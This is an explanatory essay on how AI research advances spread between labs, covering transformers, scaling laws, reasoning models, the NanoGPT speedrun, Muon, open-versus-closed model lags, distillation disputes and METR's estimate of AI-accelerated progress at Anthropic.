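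In 2014, neural translation programs read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the translation. Long sentences lost detail in the compression. Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal, worked with Bengio and Kyunghyun Cho to let the second network look back at every word of the original and weigh how much each one mattered for the next word of the translation. Their paper made the mechanism, called attention, available to everyone. Others were close to the same idea, including Alex Graves, who had used something similar in 2013 to generate handwriting. Bahdanau later described attention as a nearly obvious idea that had needed faster chips.

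In 2017, eight researchers working at Google dropped the word-by-word network and built a translation model around attention alone. In their transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each word's query with every word's key, then mixes the values according to how well they match:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. A chip can do this for all the words at once, so transformers train much faster than the networks they replaced.

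Many of the other parts came from outside Google. Microsoft researchers in Beijing had introduced residual connections in 2015, and a group in Toronto had published a way to keep signals between layers in a stable range. The method for splitting rare words into pieces came from Edinburgh. Google's team contributed the overall design and several refinements, all of which it published.

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, used a cut-down version of Google's transformer that another Google team had described a few months earlier. Google researchers had also tried a similar kind of pretraining on older types of network in 2015. OpenAI then kept making the model bigger, from 117 million parameters to 175 billion in 2020.

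Rival labs also built on each other's rules for scaling up models. Baidu researchers reported in 2017 that error falls predictably as models and datasets grow. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022, recommending that both increase by about 3.2 times. They tested the correction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute.

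OpenAI's mistake about how to balance model size and data came partly from using the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. Several developers, including DeepMind, had built models that were too large for their data. A rival could find the error because OpenAI had published its method, whereas a laboratory working in secret would have had to find it without outside help.

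People carried knowledge between companies too. The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had all left Google by 2023, most of them to start companies. Łukasz Kaiser instead joined OpenAI, where he worked on o1, the first reasoning model.

### Reasoning models

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it disclosed only the main idea behind the model. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the training algorithm, the data or the way it graded answers, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

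Much of what a rival needed was already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. Another group, at Stanford and Google, had trained a model on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to right answers. In February 2024, seven months before o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO, an algorithm that simplified a method OpenAI had released in 2017.

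GRPO has a model answer the same question many times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts. The four correct ones earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The method needs no second network to estimate the expected reward.

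Outsiders had to guess the rest, and many thought that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps or that OpenAI had trained a grader to score each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well for it. DeepSeek may have learned from o1 mostly that the general approach was worth a large investment.

DeepSeek's own answer, released about four months after o1, was simpler. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, explains that the company started from its DeepSeek-V3 base model and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, without using any human-written examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult high-school mathematics competition, but it mixed languages and its output was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fixed this by starting again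 with a few thousand readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning, training on selected answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek's paper. Like DeepSeek, it rewarded final answers and used neither tree search nor a grader for each step. The two companies probably developed the method separately, though both knew about o1 and had read the same earlier papers. Alibaba and Google did not need DeepSeek's paper either, since they had already released reasoning models in late 2024. The paper mattered much more to smaller groups. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30.

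OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied distilling them on purpose. Since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, DeepSeek could hardly have copied most of R1's abilities directly from o1.

Rediscovery makes it harder for a leader to keep an advantage, because rivals may find the same method without a leak. It also weakens Hanson's warning about isolation, since a laboratory that cuts itself off may discover some of the methods it would otherwise have borrowed.

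### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest run by the researcher Keller Jordan, has a log of its history, whereas most histories of AI methods depend on memory and citations. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model until its prediction error on a set of web pages falls to 3.28. The fastest program wins, and its code becomes the starting point for everyone else.

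Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and other volunteers set the first record in May 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes to train a model. By April 2026, 38 contributors had set 82 records and made training 33 times as fast, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that people eventually cut the training time to 79.7 seconds, and that an automated system built by the company Recursive then cut it to 77.5 seconds.

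Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's log from early 2025, shows that the first steps were uneven. Five of the first 20 improvements each cut training time by more than a fifth. Together they made training five times as fast, almost half of the 33-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of these records combined several changes, so the log makes progress look more uneven than it was. From record 19 to April 2026, no single step cut the time by more than 8%.

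| Record | Main change | Minutes before and after | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | 31.4 → 24.9 | Invented for speedruns, using published mathematics |
| 7 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 → 12.0 | Imported |
| 11 | Extra shortcuts between layers | 7.8 → 7.2 | Adapted from a network for images |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 7.2 → 5.0 | Imported from PyTorch |

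In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) used an AI model to help sort 77 records by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, about 86% of the gain came from importing or adapting. But only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, as contestants caught up with existing research and had to produce more ideas of their own.

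METR estimates that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of labor while catching up, before record 19, and about $2,500 afterwards. An invented change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one. These figures are very rough, since they rely on interviews with two contributors and estimates from an AI model, and they leave out the work of the people who devised the imported ideas. Still, they fit the distributed account, in which followers progress more easily than leaders.

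The contest was open to anyone, yet ten people produced 90% of the speedup. METR interviewed two of them, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That may be true only at this scale, where a training run takes a couple of minutes.

### AI agents in the contest

In 2025, the contest also became a test of whether AI agents could reproduce known advances. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of its steps into tasks. An agent received the previous record's code and had to match the next record, sometimes with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. The agents tested struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

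Newer agents have made improvements of their own. Four records up to April 2026 list an AI system and a person as co-authors. One system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had spotted. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but about as deep as typical human ones from the same period. Nobody disclosed how much the systems had cost to run, how often they had failed or how closely people had guided them.

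METR then ran six models on the March 2026 code, spending up to $10,000 on each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly what one or two human records achieve. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, but found that most were small adjustments that would not help other models.

Two experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, give a better idea of how much agents borrow. Both used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. In the first experiment in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents could read other contestants' latest submissions. After about 10,000 runs, one based on Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, beating the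 best human result of 2,990. Claude found one of its most useful ingredients only because the staff restarted it, which led it to check the latest human submissions. In the second experiment, the company required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a second test, in which 18 models worked without internet access. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234, although it had reached 2,950 in the first experiment, where it could see work by people and by Claude. This suggests that borrowing helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but it also had far more time and some human help in the first experiment.

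Most of the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best models repeated doubtful experiments, retried ideas that had failed earlier, and removed changes that no longer helped. They had learned from published research before the test, perhaps including some of the contest's own code.

### Muon's route to Moonshot

Muon, the third record, shows how far an idea from the contest could travel. After each batch of text, an optimizer works out a table of changes to the parameters. A few patterns usually dominate this table and drown out the others. Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong by applying the same formula to the table five times. The formula changes the strength s of each pattern as follows:

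new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A pattern with a starting strength of 0.1 goes through 0.34, 0.99, 0.71 and 1.11 and ends at 0.71, and one that starts ten times weaker, at 0.01, ends at almost the same strength, 0.70. The calculation adds less than 2% to the training time. According to the contest's log, Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same data.

The log also records what Jordan borrowed. Jeremy Bernstein, who shares credit for the record, had sent Jordan a draft of his paper with Laker Newhouse. The draft suggested using this type of repeated formula, which goes back to a mathematician's work in 1933, to speed up Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer. Jordan and his collaborators found many of the details by experiment in an earlier image-recognition contest. He described Muon in a blog post and released the code, and OpenAI soon hired him.

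In February 2025, less than five months after the record, Moonshot published a version of Muon for large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's researchers added a standard method for keeping parameters small and adjusted the size of the changes to different parts of the network. They used this version to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the model. In July, Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the contest's model. At that size, Muon needed another fix to stop attention scores from growing out of control.

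Other developers later adopted Muon. METR notes that the Chinese company Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two Nvidia model designs, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that it consistently matched or beat AdamW, the usual optimizer. Keeping AdamW for one type of layer improved the results.

Muon's development was therefore distributed at nearly every stage, but a large developer still had to do substantial work before it was useful at scale. Muon is also unusually successful for a speedrun method. The contest's organizers warn that some of the other tricks probably won't work in large models. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds no speedrun method whose benefit clearly grows with scale, as the transformer's does. Smaller projects have adopted more of the speedrun's methods. In a post quoted by Willison (2026),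 Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the improvements that let him train a model better than GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019.

### Advances that leave no trail

Case histories can miss public work as well as secret methods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the contest's 2025 improvements had appeared only in its code.

Release dates can also mislead about when an advance began. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers were excited about the mathematical ability of an internal project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If that link is right, OpenAI had been working on the approach for at least ten months before anyone outside the company could try the result.

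An advance from July 2025 fits the single-system account more closely. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Its researchers credited new, general techniques for training models on work that is hard to check automatically. They did not publish those techniques, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the method was OpenAI's own.

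OpenAI kept its method private, but other labs also reached gold-medal level. Google DeepMind announced the same score that month. In November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that performed at that level and explained how it had trained one model to grade proofs and another to write proofs that would pass. DeepSeek may have rediscovered OpenAI's approach or found a different one.

A company would find it easier to hide a method that only made training cheaper. Rivals might notice lower prices or better models, but they could just as easily attribute these to more chips. If the leading laboratories have many such methods, case histories will make the field look more distributed than it is.

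## How far followers trail the leader

Case histories show whether rivals eventually get hold of an advance. The delay is easier to measure, because anyone can test a released model. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a company's online service. The main open-weight developers are Chinese companies with much less computing power than the American leaders, so these measurements roughly compare followers with leaders.

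### Measuring a lag

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to count the days from when a leading model first scored as high to when the follower's weights came out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

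Lags measured on release days tend to be lower than averages over time, because a lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. If a better open-weight model came out every 60 days and each was 64 days behind on release, the lag would average 94 days. Among earlier flagship models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used a different index and found lags from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3.

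All of these figures measure the age of the leader's equivalent model, not how far ahead the leader is now. The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and K3.1 Pro scored 337. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind. A laboratory could therefore start to pull away without immediately affecting the measured lag, which would become unusually long only after followers had failed to catch up in the usual time.

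scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also estimated how long followers would need to match the best existing model. In July 2026, trend lines suggested that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April release, more than twice the backward-looking lag at the time. This now looks too long. K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November, and scaling01 rated Fable 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, which suggests a lag of roughly seven months. The two calculations use different indexes, so this is only a rough check.

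### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's capability index. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at programming. On a test of hard mathematics, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

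Researchers also use different rules for when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly better, allowing for the uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

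Followers look closest on tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, used 17 tests and found lags of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers may train on public questions by accident or tune their models to do well on them. But the private tests may overstate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and technical faults there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, which may have made closed models look better.

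The Artificial Analysis index shows how much changing the tests can matter. The table draws on *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and a July update from Artificial Analysis (2026). The last two rows come from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

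| Time | Leading model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | GPT-5.2 (51) | GLM-4.7 (42) | 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (60) | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro (54) | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (60) | Kimi K3 (57) | 3 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (53) | Kimi K3 (44) | 9 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) | 18 |

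In September, Artificial Analysis dropped a test that the best models had mastered, added harder ones and gave more weight to private questions. K3 went from two points behind at the start of the month to nine points behind on the revised index. The new tests probably explain much of the change, but the comparison also switched from Fable 5 to the newer Fable 5.1. By November, when the gap was 18 points, both the tests and the models had changed again. Soon afterwards, Raschka's index, which is meant for comparisons over time, gave a lag of only about three months.

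Lags also differ by skill. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer tests of that kind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

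Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index never meet.

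*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which one laboratory makes a large advance and the others work out what it did and close the gap. Across three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), the time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Three eras give only two such comparisons, and the leader may already have a better model by the time a follower matches its first. *How far behind are open models* found instead that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

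### Close races among the leaders

Gaps between the leading closed developers are smaller. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI took the lead in August 2025 with GPT-5. Google overtook it with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 and lost the lead to GPT-5.2 after 23 days. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026, and held it for 14 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The lead changed hands four times in under four months. Some of these changes may be noise, because the scores are uncertain by several points and the last two models differ by only about one point.

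Anthropic has since had a longer run at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. It took first place with Fable 5 in June 2026 and was also first in August with Opus 5 and in late November with Fable 5.2. But Fable 5 was only one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led one of the main programming-agent tests in September.

Copying probably doesn't explain how the leaders stay so close. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes three months as a plausible length for a training run. A company that regains first place in two or three weeks must have started its model long before it saw its rival's. The two companies may still have used the same published research while working in parallel.

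In July 2026, only six laboratories had a model that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from two in early June. The top three models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and, briefly, the open-weight developer Moonshot.

How fast the leaders are improving relative to each other would be better evidence on the single-system account than which one is first. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot were gaining 14 to 16. A private advantage would produce this kind of difference. But Anthropic's rate falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate from Anthropic's own index.

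### How improvements reach followers

Followers have to get more capability out of less computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Followers can partly make up for this by borrowing other developers' ideas, but only if they gain more from doing so than the leaders do.

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two changes to the network design that Moonshot had published before it used them in K3. Moonshot said these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its previous model. Any American company can also use the published changes without telling anyone, so papers may not narrow the gap.

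Downloadable weights mostly help companies that build on other followers' work, because the leaders keep the weights of their best models private. Many people can legally download K3 but can't run it, because its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and the setup in Mozilla's report uses at least 64 AI chips.

Researchers carry knowledge when they change jobs, though nobody seems to have measured how much. They move both to and from the leading labs. Epoch AI mentions people who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help the leaders at least as much as the followers.

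Competitors also learn from a released product that something is possible. After Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with great accuracy, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they need to do research even though they can watch the leaders.

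Distillation probably helps followers most. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output were enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Gains vary widely between tests. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed several-fold, but not tenfold. A follower would still need its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

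### What keeps improvements from spreading

Secrecy about methods slows rivals down, and companies now also hide much of their models' reasoning. Developers training a follower model want that reasoning because it shows how to reach an answer, not just the answer. But the secrecy is incomplete as long as anyone can query the leading model. Some developers have asked models to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives them a substitute for the hidden text.

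Companies have responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, stricter checks on accounts and changes that make outputs less useful for training. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate their defenses. American agencies have suggested that companies secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

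Chip controls limit the use of knowledge more than its spread. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2026 it tightened the rules on renting them to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu reportedly delayed releases as a result. Huawei's next AI chip will do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if these limits and the defenses against distillation hold. Such a lag would partly reflect a lack of chips.

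Leading companies can also keep a model to themselves. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave outsiders limited access. Lags calculated from release dates leave out this period of internal use. Withholding a model also lengthens the actual lag, because followers can't distill it through customer accounts. According to scaling01, K3 appeared to catch up mainly because American companies were withholding their best models.

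### Whether Chinese developers depend on distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic claimed that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

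The American government soon made similar claims. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House memo in April. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. In September, three security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those companies build models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

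China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations as lacking evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It points to the very short time between American and Chinese releases, and claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. Several leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla calls the claim about K3 "asserted, and unshown". Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in the dispute, as does Anthropic.

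The evidence that distillation happened is fairly strong, at least in MiniMax's case. Anthropic linked the traffic to MiniMax's product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. It is much less clear how much the outputs improved anyone's models. The accusers describe the number and type of requests, but have not compared a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them.

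Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long, they would have produced about 1.2 billion tokens, well below the 4 billion used to distill R1. This makes it hard to attribute most of DeepSeek's ability to the accounts that Anthropic found. But the September advisory alleges that DeepSeek also targeted OpenAI's, Google's and SpaceXAI's models from late 2024, so the total number of tokens it collected could be much larger.

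Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, too soon to have trained a model of that size from scratch on Fable's answers. Moonshot could have used those answers in the last stages of training, and could have distilled earlier Claude models before that. K3's new design features also suggest that Moonshot did substantial research of its own. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the techniques behind K3's performance as unconventional. Distillation probably helped Moonshot, but the public evidence doesn't show that K3 depended on it.

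### Two readings of a short lag

A lag of two or three months fits the distributed account if developers learn from one another and each adds something. It also fits a field in which one or two leaders do nearly all the original work and everyone else copies it. In that case, the followers would stall if the leaders stopped releasing models.

OpenAI and Google have traded the lead, which counts against the second reading for the largest companies, since a company that only copies another cannot get ahead of it. For open-weight developers, the evidence is mixed. K3 beat every American model on a test of web design, but a follower could distill a general ability and then improve one narrow skill through further training. Amazon has plenty of chips, yet its Ergo trailed by 175 days, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had trailed by only 64. Moonshot may have distilled more than Amazon or done better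 research.

The clearest test would be to cut followers off from the leaders' new models for about a year while the followers' supply of chips kept growing as before. Followers that do useful research of their own should surpass the last models they had access to and keep improving, perhaps more slowly, while those that mainly copy should level off near those models' abilities. Progress would have to be measured on private benchmarks, because a developer can raise its models' scores on public ones without making the models more capable.

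Stronger defenses against distillation nearly created this test in the autumn of 2026, but the United States tightened the chip rules at about the same time. If Chinese models now fall further behind, either change could be the cause. Comparing companies with similar chips but different access to the leaders' outputs would help separate their effects. Researchers would also need to know how much the leaders take from followers' papers and released models, since followers could contribute a great deal to the frontier without reaching it first.

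## Measurements inside the leading laboratories

Outsiders can compare followers' models only with those a leader has released, but the single-system account is mainly about what happens before release, when a company's newest AI helps build the next one. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and OpenAI published figures on how its own researchers use agents. AI is clearly helping with research at both companies, but it is much less clear whether this help is moving either of them further ahead of other developers.

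### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

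The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

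The result depends on which models go into the comparison and on what shape the analyst expects the trend to have.

| Comparison | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
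| dprkay's fit, which also allows a one-time jump | 1.63 |

The unreleased models extend the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out a reading that the released models alone would allow, which is that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change of pace before or after.

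A combination of the two is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, also matches the data well. The difference between a jump and a steeper trend matters for forecasts because a company benefits from a jump only once. With about a year of data and few models, it is also hard to tell whether the faster pace is steady or still increasing. A strong self-improvement loop would require the pace to keep increasing.

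### Catching up or pulling ahead

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other developers might be misleading.

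Both figures could also be right. As an invented example, suppose the best models from any company used to gain 14 points a year, while Anthropic, some way behind, gained 10. Anthropic then speeds up to 19 and takes the lead. Its pace has risen 1.9-fold, but the frontier's has risen only about 1.4-fold (19/14 ≈ 1.36). A company's acceleration can therefore exaggerate the frontier's. Some of Anthropic's extra speed would come from catching up, which is easier when someone else has already shown what works.

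Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was of this kind. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, gives a more specific explanation. On Epoch AI's public index, the frontier's pace roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Because each company sped up once, at different times, the frontier as a whole never reached four times its original pace.

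nostalgebraist asks why we should not conclude that Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. If that is what happened, the acceleration is a good example of the distributed account, since a method that one company pioneered eventually sped up another. One difficulty is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before its pace changed. The explanation therefore needs Anthropic to have taken until late in the year to use the method at sufficient scale.

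According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI measured its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index, 17% above Epoch AI's 14 for the frontier. That is far short of a doubling like Anthropic's, and OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version than on the original. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, we might expect a larger effect at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily. However, their use of agents grew fastest in the summer and autumn of 2026, perhaps too late to have much effect on the models measured.

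This is the closest thing to a measurement of the leader's relative pace, the quantity that best separates the two accounts. It weakly supports the single-system account, because Anthropic seems to have improved faster than OpenAI over the past year. But a late start with reasoning training would produce the same pattern for a while. The difference should persist or grow if it comes from a private loop, whereas Anthropic should slow to roughly the pace of the others if it is catching up.

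### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. That help would therefore be making the company about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mostly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

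METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But a company could also speed up research by adding staff, data or chips for experiments, without making its largest training runs grow any faster. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

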